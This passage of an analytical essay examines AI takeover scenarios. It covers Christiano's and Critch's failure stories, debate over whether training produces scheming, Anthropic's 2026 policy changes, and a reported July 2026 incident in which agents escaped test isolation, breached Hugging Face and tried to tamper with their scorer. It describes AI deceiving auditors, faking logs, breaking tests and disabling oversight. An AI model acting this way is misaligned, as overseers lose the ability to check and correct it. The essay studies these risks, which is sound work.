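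Christiano agreed that Vox had misread Part II. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military as a central example. But he did not want to centre the story on robot armies, because he expected failure soon after it became possible, before machines could beat a united humanity in open war. Readers who pictured such a war might conclude that unity and stability would save them, when these would only buy time. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that people need to know this to understand where the story leads. Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought the scene in which a general's order is ignored was basically accurate.

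In the same exchange, Christiano said that Part I describes the last period in which people could still have acted. He said this period might seem short to an onlooker, with a takeover following perhaps a year or so later. He called the essay misleading in that respect, especially its remark about human values still having some influence as people spread through the stars. Shulman doubted that a world in which people had only partly lost control could last at all. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

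### The argument from counting goals

Christiano's reason for worry, that many goals lead to influence-seeking and few do not, is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from it will probably be an X. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this in a report on "scheming", where an AI behaves well in training to gain power later. He argued that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so.

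The best-known attack on this reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), which shows that the same logic gives a false result for a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which the network trained on only 992 problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any of those sums for each of the other 99,999,008. Nearly all such functions are useless on new problems, and the share that gets even half of them right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. By the counting logic, the network should have memorized its examples and learned nothing about addition, but such networks do well on problems they haven't seen.

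The space does contain bad networks. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a classifier for failing on unseen data. The researchers found networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and close to chance on everything else, often near the ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training avoided these networks and reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data. It therefore strongly favours some solutions over others, so a count that treats them all as equally likely is misleading.

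They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The results depend on how the outcomes are divided up. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50 per cent chance. They also reject the idea that an AI has a slot for its goal, which training fills more or less at random. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, and behaviour comes from the training data. They put the probability that scheming would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

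One of several replies under the essay was that a proper count has to weight goals by how easily training finds them. Far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a count of settings does predict that networks will learn addition. This doesn't imply that they will learn human values, because the intended goal is unlikely to be the simplest one available.

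The same commenter argued that training corrects a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition, because the network gets wrong answers. But a system that understands it is in training can give the right answers whatever its goal is, so its goal can't be inferred from its answers. The commenter granted that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it, and doubted that deception was a good description of current language models. Another commenter observed that overfitting, or learning the examples instead of the rule, was a real problem until researchers found ways to prevent it, and that nobody yet knows an equivalent way to prevent scheming.

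Those who side with Belrose and Pope can also cite an experiment, in which an agent was trained to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless wrong goals still fitted the data. This is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but the agent was far too simple to pretend to have the goal its trainers intended.

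On this evidence, I think Belrose and Pope have the stronger case about bare counting. Christiano's point about gradual training is an early version of their argument.

The estimate of 0.1 per cent is harder to accept. Scheming isn't nearly impossible just because the argument for it is weak, and Belrose and Pope offer only brief evidence that training works against it. The experiments they cite also come from machine learning, while Christiano's argument about selection covers companies and other institutions too.

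Even if power is useful for most goals, a system may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe would have to show that AI agents care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this. He also told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

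Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That condition fits Part II, where systems cooperate until a crisis gives them such a chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assumptions about how goals are distributed by starting from an agent's need to persist, but concedes that the result is "an incentive, not a prediction".

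### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents provided a real case in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible.

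Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

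Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that graded them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the answers to their test. Some agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They already had a general method of producing the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that some agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials.

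The agents' main motive fits Part I well, because they pursued a score that was a proxy for skill at the task. But they did so partly by gaining access to other organizations' systems and trying to tamper with the checks on their work, which is the behaviour Part II describes. Christiano had written that there is no clean line between a proxy that breaks down and a system that has stopped pursuing it. He had also expected the same problems to occur inside an AI laboratory, instead of across the world, if progress were fast.

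Unlike the patient systems of Part II, the agents did not behave well for years while waiting for a moment when nobody could stop them, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They resemble the automated company that takes the money and runs, an early failure that people can still learn from, though it is less certain that they will. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

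The incident also bears on Ngo's doubt about coordination. Hundreds of agents organized themselves without being told to, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. However, they all faced the same scorer and most of the activity came from one model, whereas AI systems working for rival companies would have less in common. One agent also judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

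These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), traces the behaviour back more than two months before the attack and calls it a failure of alignment as much as of security. That doesn't settle how the behaviour arose. METR wants independent investigations to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If training rewarded successful cheating, the agents learned to cheat from a faulty score, and better scoring might prevent a repetition. If nobody can find such a cause,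 Christiano's worry about what a search over policies can turn up becomes harder to dismiss.

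## Christiano's 2021 story: oversight that keeps falling behind

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in April 2021, describes a society that responds well when AI systems exploit flaws in how they are scored. People notice each failure, improve their measures and use AI to check other AI, and for years this works. They still lose control, because the world becomes harder to check faster than their checking improves.

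In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts, and did not offer it as a forecast. He doubted that a real society would be so competent, and thought a messier story was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft much earlier and civilization collapses, along with its ability to correct them. But the competence makes the story more useful, because a disaster that depended on people being foolish would suggest only that they should be more careful.

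### Outer and inner alignment

Some plans for building aligned AI have two steps. The first, called outer alignment, is to find a training objective that captures what people want well enough. The second, called inner alignment, is to make sure that the trained system pursues that objective and nothing else.

On AXRP in December 2021, Christiano illustrated the difference between outer and inner failures with an AI that manages a warehouse. Developers use records of its deliveries to train it further. People want the goods to arrive, but the training rewards good records. If the system learns to produce good records, falsifying them where necessary, the failure is outer. If its goal is paperclips and it runs the warehouse well only so that developers will build more systems like it, the failure is inner. Christiano called the paperclip case far more speculative. He also warned that the two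 terms suit only some approaches to alignment, and that people can't generally sort a system's faults into outer and inner ones by looking at it.

In the 2021 story, the inner problem is surprisingly small. Even in new situations, the systems keep trying to make things look good to people, who judge with the help of instruments and other AI. Christiano considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story, but it isolates the effect of a bad objective. The systems deceive people because deception scores well, and none of them is hiding a separate goal until it can seize power. The story therefore doesn't depend on the kind of scheming that Belrose and Pope think training almost never produces. If the story is believable, eliminating scheming completely would not be enough to keep people in control.

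Christiano expected failure to come somewhat earlier if the systems learned other goals. A system whose only goal was the reward recorded for its own copy would need to capture only the hardware that copy ran on. One with a hidden goal would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled. Neither would have to fool all the world's sensors, so adding sensors would help less against them.

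### A boom that people stop understanding

The story opens with AI running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated funds invest based on forecasts and audits that AI also produced. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and want a share. Defence contractors use AI to design drones. American officials want the boom to go as fast at home as in China, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant. People can still make sense of events at this point.

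Then the work becomes too complicated for people to judge directly. Engineers could once train a system to propose factory designs that looked good to them, but now they can't tell why one robot is better than another, or how much quality a design gives up to save money. The case for an investment rests on strange predictions about the economy six months ahead. People therefore judge the work by its results. Amazon pays its shareholders, customers like the products, savings grow, and American cities stay safe in simulated wars.

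In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a 2023 talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano made the general point that the less time or knowledge people have to examine a decision, the more they have to let the AI act and then train it on the results.

### One patch, step by step

The first failures are familiar kinds of dishonesty, and people fix each one by improving the measure. The last column of the table gives one way the improved measure could still fail.

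| Failure | Repair | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An investment adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme | A large penalty if the gains later prove fraudulent | A fraud that nobody ever discovers |
| A factory and its auditors report earnings that don't exist | Scoring by the corrected figures, with a penalty | A false report that nobody corrects |
| Drones let the enemy take a city but make its communications look normal | Checks by satellite and other means | False readings from every source at once |

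The adviser's training rewarded it for the money in its client's account, and a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, makes the account look healthy. The client discovers the fraud when they try to withdraw the money. Regulators eventually close the fund, but people with bad advisers lose a lot. The developers then add the penalty. The system has enough examples to learn what fraud is, and it stops making investments that people would later recognize as fraudulent.

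The new objective is much better than the old one, because people discover many frauds. But the adviser can satisfy it either by investing honestly or by finding a fraud that no auditor will report. People close this gap by auditing the auditors. They put cameras in the auditors' offices and record their email in case anyone threatens them, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. A successful fraud must now corrupt the auditors, the cameras and the links together. This is far harder than running a Ponzi scheme, but people would also be far less likely to discover it.

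On AXRP, Christiano compared such a system to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. The employee may fool a manager who reviews the work every week, so the manager starts to look back over a month, and later over years. Each extension fixes all the faults seen so far, but any remaining faults take longer to appear or are more elaborate than those the manager has seen. In the worst case, the systems would get perfect reviews forever because people never discovered the deception or no longer controlled the reviews.

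Penalising bad behaviour can also train a system to prevent the penalty instead of behaving well. In his 2023 talk, Christiano listed increasingly severe tricks, such as flattering the evaluator, breaking the tests, faking the logs, and taking over a server so that nobody can reconstruct what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower humanity, and nobody can ever correct their scores. If a system takes over a server and people mark it down, training might produce a system that leaves servers alone, or one that makes sure nobody can mark it down. Both avoid the penalty, and he didn't know which of them training would favour. He also didn't expect systems to try each trick openly, because a system that understood how people respond would give up the tricks they were likely to detect.

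A clean record would then prove little, because honest systems sometimes fail by accident (see Part II on careless tests). Suppose people think a system is 90 per cent likely to be honest and 10 per cent likely to be evasive. Suppose also that an honest system accidentally sets off an alarm in one month out of a hundred, while an evasive one is careful never to do so. After five years without an alarm, the chance that the system is evasive has risen from 10 to about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a clean record raises suspicion whenever evasive systems set off fewer alarms than honest ones.

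Some current systems behave like those in the early part of the story. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one person's experience rather than a measurement, and it is evidence only for the start of the cycle, because a user could still notice the faults.

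### When the reports stay good

Eventually, most automated factories make parts for other automated factories. Academics study AI-designed machines but contribute little themselves. Chief executives can discuss their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points, and army commanders don't understand the army.

When drones that nobody can trace threaten to rob and kidnap people, cities install automated defences and governments find rules that make attacks traceable. People can't follow the surveillance and bookkeeping that the rules depend on, but they can see that they are safe. They also know that the treaties between states at least roughly work, because nobody is dying.

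Warnings gradually become useless. At first, AI watchdogs can explain why some development might cause trouble, and people act on what they learn. But a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and eventually nobody can tell the true stories from the false ones. Some auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Neither answer depends on the facts, so people learn nothing from either. People can take a factory apart and follow a component along the supply chain and still not learn what the component is for.

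In the end the system for detecting problems breaks down without leaving a trace in any report. Machines sabotage or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with records that show perfect news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and the people who survive have no power.

A reader asked why no inspector AI would earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that people would train some systems to do that if they could understand the evidence. The plan must therefore involve events that people can't follow even when someone points out every hidden problem. In his account, the machines compete with one another all the time, for example to sell rival brands of hamburger, but many of them would do better if people were deceived.

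This is the hardest part of the story to believe, and Christiano said it was more pessimistic than his usual view. He thought AI would more likely have time to solve alignment, or help people reorganize the world, before events became so hard to understand. In the story, AI takes about three years to completely transform a world that was only slightly strange. He thought that was a bit fast, and found the story much less frightening at a slower pace.

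### Why people could not take the work back

Christiano said on AXRP that it would be hard to take work back from AI, partly because people would depend on it and nothing else would do the work nearly as well.

The other is that people may not know things are going badly until it is too late. Christiano imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of about human ability. A firm that catches an employee stealing loses some money and hires a replacement. If the 100 billion systems proved untrustworthy, they might already have seized whatever people would need to replace them. This goes further than the loss of skills Clarke described, because even people who had kept their skills would face resistance from the AI systems that did almost all the work.

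Christiano thought people would make little effort to resist, so he didn't expect this to end in open war. They would end up like the general in Part II whose order is ignored, and would never find out whom to hold responsible.

In 2023 Christiano added that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take over. People would be safe because the systems didn't want to take over, and because people had waited to hand over so much power until they were confident of that. He thought AI systems couldn't yet take over, since people would probably cope if every system trained by deep learning turned against them that day.

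### Would people slow down?

In Christiano's story, society doesn't slow down or keep to simpler systems that it can check, even after false audits and automated fraud. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why people would choose repairs that predictably left the worst outcome still possible. Christiano replied that the choice wouldn't look foolish to them. The systems would have behaved well for years, and people would expect any serious misconduct to come to light in time. Whether some worse kind of misconduct was possible would be a difficult empirical question. As in Part I, worried people would have no clear remedy to demand, and others would tell them that if they held back, someone else would go ahead and do it worse.

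For a long time in the story, people could still shut the automated economy down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and it has AI forecasts that show how. Governments welcome safety rules that don't make the country less competitive. Christiano assumes that a country needs AI capable of long-range planning to keep up, and that this ability also makes the AI dangerous, so switching to simpler systems wouldn't solve the problem. Meanwhile, people get beautiful new homes and better health and education, which makes it hard to argue that anything is wrong.

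Christiano thought the response to COVID-19 supported his view. He placed it at about the 25th percentile of what he would have expected, and said it should settle arguments that start by asking why people wouldn't just take some obvious step. He also repeated a friend's remark that the pandemic was like an ink-blot test, in which everyone saw the lesson they already expected. The pandemic also showed that people will accept enormous disruption when a danger is visible, but the danger in this story isn't visible.

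The treaties are a weaker point in the story. If states can agree to prevent the worst offences, they might also agree to pause together, so that none falls behind. A reader proposed using AI to negotiate such an agreement and design its enforcement. Christiano thought this feasible, and possibly the easiest way to avoid the failure. Competition explains why no country pauses alone, but the story relies on apparent success to explain why they don't all pause together. It also assumes that alignment research fails. Christiano expected a huge amount of it during these years, much of it done by AI, but left it out of the story.

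### A failure of coordination and of alignment

In the discussion of his story, Christiano said that every machine in it was misaligned, rather than trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interacted. For example, the adviser can easily predict that its client would object to a Ponzi scheme, but it buys in anyway.

Rohin Shah gave more weight to competition. He read the story as a failure of both coordination and alignment, and thought it would not be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe. If the auditors and watchdogs had been trying to help, people could have relied on their warnings without checking each one. If the United States and China had trusted each other enough to stop together, they could have done so while people still understood the factories.

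Shah found the story very similar to one the AI researcher Andrew Critch had published shortly before, though Critch's puts more emphasis on coordination. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on intent alignment than on coordination, but that for any one person this difference mattered less than which problem interested them more.

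## Critch's story: an automated economy that no longer needs people

Andrew Critch published his story on 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano's. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes several ways AI could lead to human extinction without any one person, company or machine being the cause. His main example is the Production Web, a network of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. Christiano's story depends on machines that deceive the people who check them, but Critch puts more of the blame on competition, which he thinks could ruin people even if each company's AI did roughly what its owners asked.

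### How the Production Web forms

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of ordinary language. Software companies use it to build management assistants that study a firm's cash flows, messages and working relationships, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle some disputes. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives, and firms that automate less fall behind.

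The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything form a small economy with companies in materials, property, construction and utilities. Eventually these companies need nothing from firms outside the group. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

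People live well at this stage because goods and services are very cheap. The companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the paper trail needed for an audit. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies either, since the antitrust test is whether consumers benefit, and they plainly do. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

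Each company appears to be maximizing production in its industry, but its real objective is a large, opaque set of parameters that were trained to produce good business practices during the early boom. By the time everyone agrees that these objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer gain anything by pleasing people, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until people can't survive.

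### Different details, same ending

Critch tells this slow form of the story three times and changes who does what. A fourth version runs much faster.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that firms automate first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Payments | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep up |
| Regulators | Lose the paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies |
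| Ending | People die out | People die out | People die out |

In version 1b, software that writes code comes first and leads to management software. Critch wrote version 1c for readers who think that better banks and more alert regulators would have saved people. In this version, some banks keep pace, and regulators ask the companies to explain how their spending will benefit society. But countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones either relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the network down, which would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

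These versions all involve what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, a process among many agents that tends to happen no matter which of them carry out its steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route and the rest follow.

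It can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay away. Critch suspects that some dangers from AI are similar, in that aligning one system or shutting down one company may not be enough, and may be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. For example, if a court closed the leading maker of management software, its customers would still be losing business to automated rivals, so they would buy from another supplier.

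### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch thinks such a process is robust because some control loop keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold, so the room warms up again even after someone opens a window. Competition corrects slow production in a similar way. A slow firm loses customers and investors until it speeds up or shrinks, and either way the average firm gets faster. If people work more slowly than software, competition removes them too, whether they are managers, engineers or bankers. Nobody has to intend this, and Critch warns against treating the process as an agent with its own aims.

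Critch describes the disaster in two compatible ways. The first is that many agents each played a part in it, which suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. The second is that pressure to produce gradually excluded people, which suggests easing that pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, but says more work is needed to establish how much competition is tolerable. He also thinks some of these processes are good. For instance, a market in which regulators competed to control AI risks might keep up with the technology better than a single agency.

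One reader who praised the post thought it assumed too efficient an economy, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist automation. This is a fair criticism of the story's speed, but it doesn't change the direction unless something permanently protects slower firms, as a law or lasting customer loyalty might.

### A race between two firms

Competition could remove human oversight even if every firm would like to keep it. Suppose two firms share a market worth 20 a year, and people at each firm review its AI's decisions. Review takes time, so if only one firm cuts it, that firm takes 5 of its rival's business. But each firm that cuts review lets through errors that cost each firm 2, because the two share suppliers and customers. The table gives one firm's yearly profit.

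| | Rival keeps review | Rival cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 3 |
| Firm cuts review | 13 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 3 more by cutting review. The rival is in the same position, so both cut review and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Replacing one firm's AI with a perfectly loyal one doesn't change these numbers. If the firm's owners take the rival's choice as given and ask the AI what to do about review, it will honestly advise them to cut it.

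If only one firm promises to keep review, it earns 3 and its rival earns 13. The promise halves the number of errors in the market, but it also halves the firm's profit, which would be 6 if both firms cut review.

If a rule fines either firm 4 for cutting review, each firm earns more by keeping it. When its rival keeps review, a firm earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by cutting it. When its rival cuts review, the firm earns 3 by keeping it and 2 by cutting it. Both firms therefore keep review and earn 10 each. Any fine above 3 has this effect, but only if it applies to every competitor. In version 1c, the companies can move to a country without the rule, so governments end up in a race much like the one between the firms.

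If the firms compete year after year, they could also both keep review without a rule. Each could keep it as long as the other does, and cut it for good if the other ever cuts. A firm that cuts first gets 3 more in the first year and 4 less in every later year, so it comes out behind unless it cares very little about the future. But this only works if each firm can see what the other is doing, which is plausible for two firms in the same trade but much less so for thousands of companies whose workings nobody understands.

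### Where does the harm come in?

Christiano objected in the comments that an aligned firm would compete just as well, because it too would automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest a great deal, but not what happens to the proceeds. An aligned firm could reinvest nearly everything for years and still pay its shareholders when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them for people as to secure electricity for its factories. Its automated chief executive would also tell the board about the danger and ask for help in avoiding it.

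Christiano added that people already trade in competitive markets, and most of what they make ends up as things people want. He didn't see why this would change if aligned machines did the trading. He argued that shareholders could lose everything only if the machines were able to serve them much better, knew this and didn't care. He considered that an ordinary failure of intent alignment, so the Production Web would be dangerous only to the extent that its systems were misaligned.

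Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying. Companies easily strike bargains about production but struggle to agree on protecting human values, so each concession sacrifices a little of what humans value.

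Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board actually wants was a standard example of misalignment, not a borderline case. Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining different kinds of meeting. In one, a small team could fix the AI in a couple of days, so the AI is nearly aligned and competition stops the board from finishing the work. In the other, fixing the AI would take much of the effort that went into training it, so it was never close to aligned.

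They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by looking after people. Critch feared that companies with no purpose except acquiring resources would outgrow the rest, but Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that someone who saved 95 per cent of their income, in an economy that saved 99 per cent on average, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

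The result depends heavily on how much people save. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner saves. The person who saves 95 per cent then loses about a third of their share, even less than Christiano estimated. But someone who saves 25 per cent, which he gave as the current world rate, becomes only about ten times richer while the economy grows 10,000-fold, and ends up with about a thousandth of their former share. Christiano answers that people need only a small part of such a rich economy to live safely and well, so they could afford to save far more. Taxes also move wealth from those who save a lot to those who save little. People who saved as they do now might therefore live comfortably while owning almost none of the new economy.

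Critch argued that ruthless firms have their advantage early in the transition, before anyone is rich enough for these costs to be small. In his example, a group within one country comes to put efficiency ahead of human values, too gradually for the country's leaders to respond. The country pulls ahead, its rival copies the group's methods, and the two efficient groups cooperate with each other better than the countries do. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold it. Critch answered that companies that negotiate well could make deals that benefit both sides. This shows that automated companies could bargain with one another, but it doesn't explain why their bargains would sacrifice the people the companies work for.

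Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that if each government had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn its leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of powers have the economic and military strength to force a slowdown, and Shulman thought they would be motivated to do so, much as they have avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology this century until humanity died out, and about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

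Christiano is right about the story as Critch wrote it. Its companies pursue opaque objectives that nobody chose, and Critch agreed in the discussion to call them misaligned, so the Production Web doesn't show that well-aligned firms would destroy humanity. The race example doesn't show this either, because a loyal AI would also point out that both firms could earn 10 and help them negotiate a deal. The race example does show why boards might hand control to AI before it is reliable enough, and Shulman agreed that competition is the main reason anyone would trust inadequately aligned systems with so much.

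Christiano's argument also relies on firms serving their shareholders, and another commenter doubted that firms do so today. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by exploiting customers who also own its shares. An AI that faithfully pursued a higher share price could therefore harm the shareholders without disobeying anyone. The argument is even weaker for people who own no shares, because a firm could serve its shareholders perfectly and still neglect everyone else.

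### Competitive pressure in 2026

AI companies are also racing each other, and their conduct in 2026 tested Critch's claim. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to restrain itself whatever its rivals did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in the version it released on 24 February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

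Anthropic is in the position of the firm in the race example that promised to keep review and then changed its mind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The race example doesn't support a claim that strong, because one firm's restraint still halves the errors there. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions, which is the offer a firm in the example would make if it wanted both sides to keep review.

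The February decision is therefore some evidence for Critch's story, but it isn't decisive. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expected. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also justified the decision by saying that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that it might be impossible for any company to meet the strictest requirements alone. A company that wants to relax its rules also has an interest in blaming its rivals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

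The policy's history also includes evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at what it considered a reasonable cost. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Critch had acknowledged research showing that companies sometimes race to the top. These events suggest that they race to the top while safeguards cost little. Anthropic doubted that it could continue alone once safeguards became expensive.

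In July, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a call for tools to pace AI development. This fits Critch's picture of boards that would all like to slow down but won't do it separately. Semafor had already reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted any one company could slow down without help from regulators. The endorsement also gives some support to Shulman, because it shows that rivals can publicly acknowledge a shared problem. But endorsing such a call is much easier than slowing down, so the endorsement is weak evidence that they would keep to an agreement.

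Both companies also paused some training in 2026 after incidents. The pauses count against any version of Critch's claim in which competition makes it impossible for a firm to stop. The race example, where a firm that cuts review gains 5 in business and bears 2 of the damage, can easily explain them. After a serious incident, a firm may expect to bear more than 5 through lost customers, lawsuits or new regulation, and pausing is then in its own interest. A danger that doesn't show up in incidents would be a harder test of whether firms will stop. In the Production Web, the companies keep delivering cheap goods and do nothing that would alarm a board until people already depend on them.

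## Kasirzadeh's account: smaller harms that add up to collapse

In Christiano's and Critch's stories, machines end up with the power that people lose. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a catastrophe in which the machines break down along with everything else. Over many years, AI systems do limited damage to politics, markets and public trust. Then a crisis that people could once have survived causes a collapse from which they never recover. Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, circulated the paper in 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2025.

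### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe either kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh calls the risk "decisive" when the catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. She calls it "accumulative" when smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do permanent damage.

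A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption that could reach almost every part of the world. On the accumulative route, by contrast, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt a few parts of society. For instance, trading software unsettles markets and fabricated videos unsettle elections. These disruptions make one another worse, and society becomes less able to correct each new one.

Researchers who worry about extinction have tended to treat bias, surveillance and misinformation as a separate subject. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh argues that some, though not all, of these harms could be early steps towards an existential catastrophe. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" in a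 milder sense, for harm that builds up through people's repeated everyday use of AI, and treats this as distinct from existential risk.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

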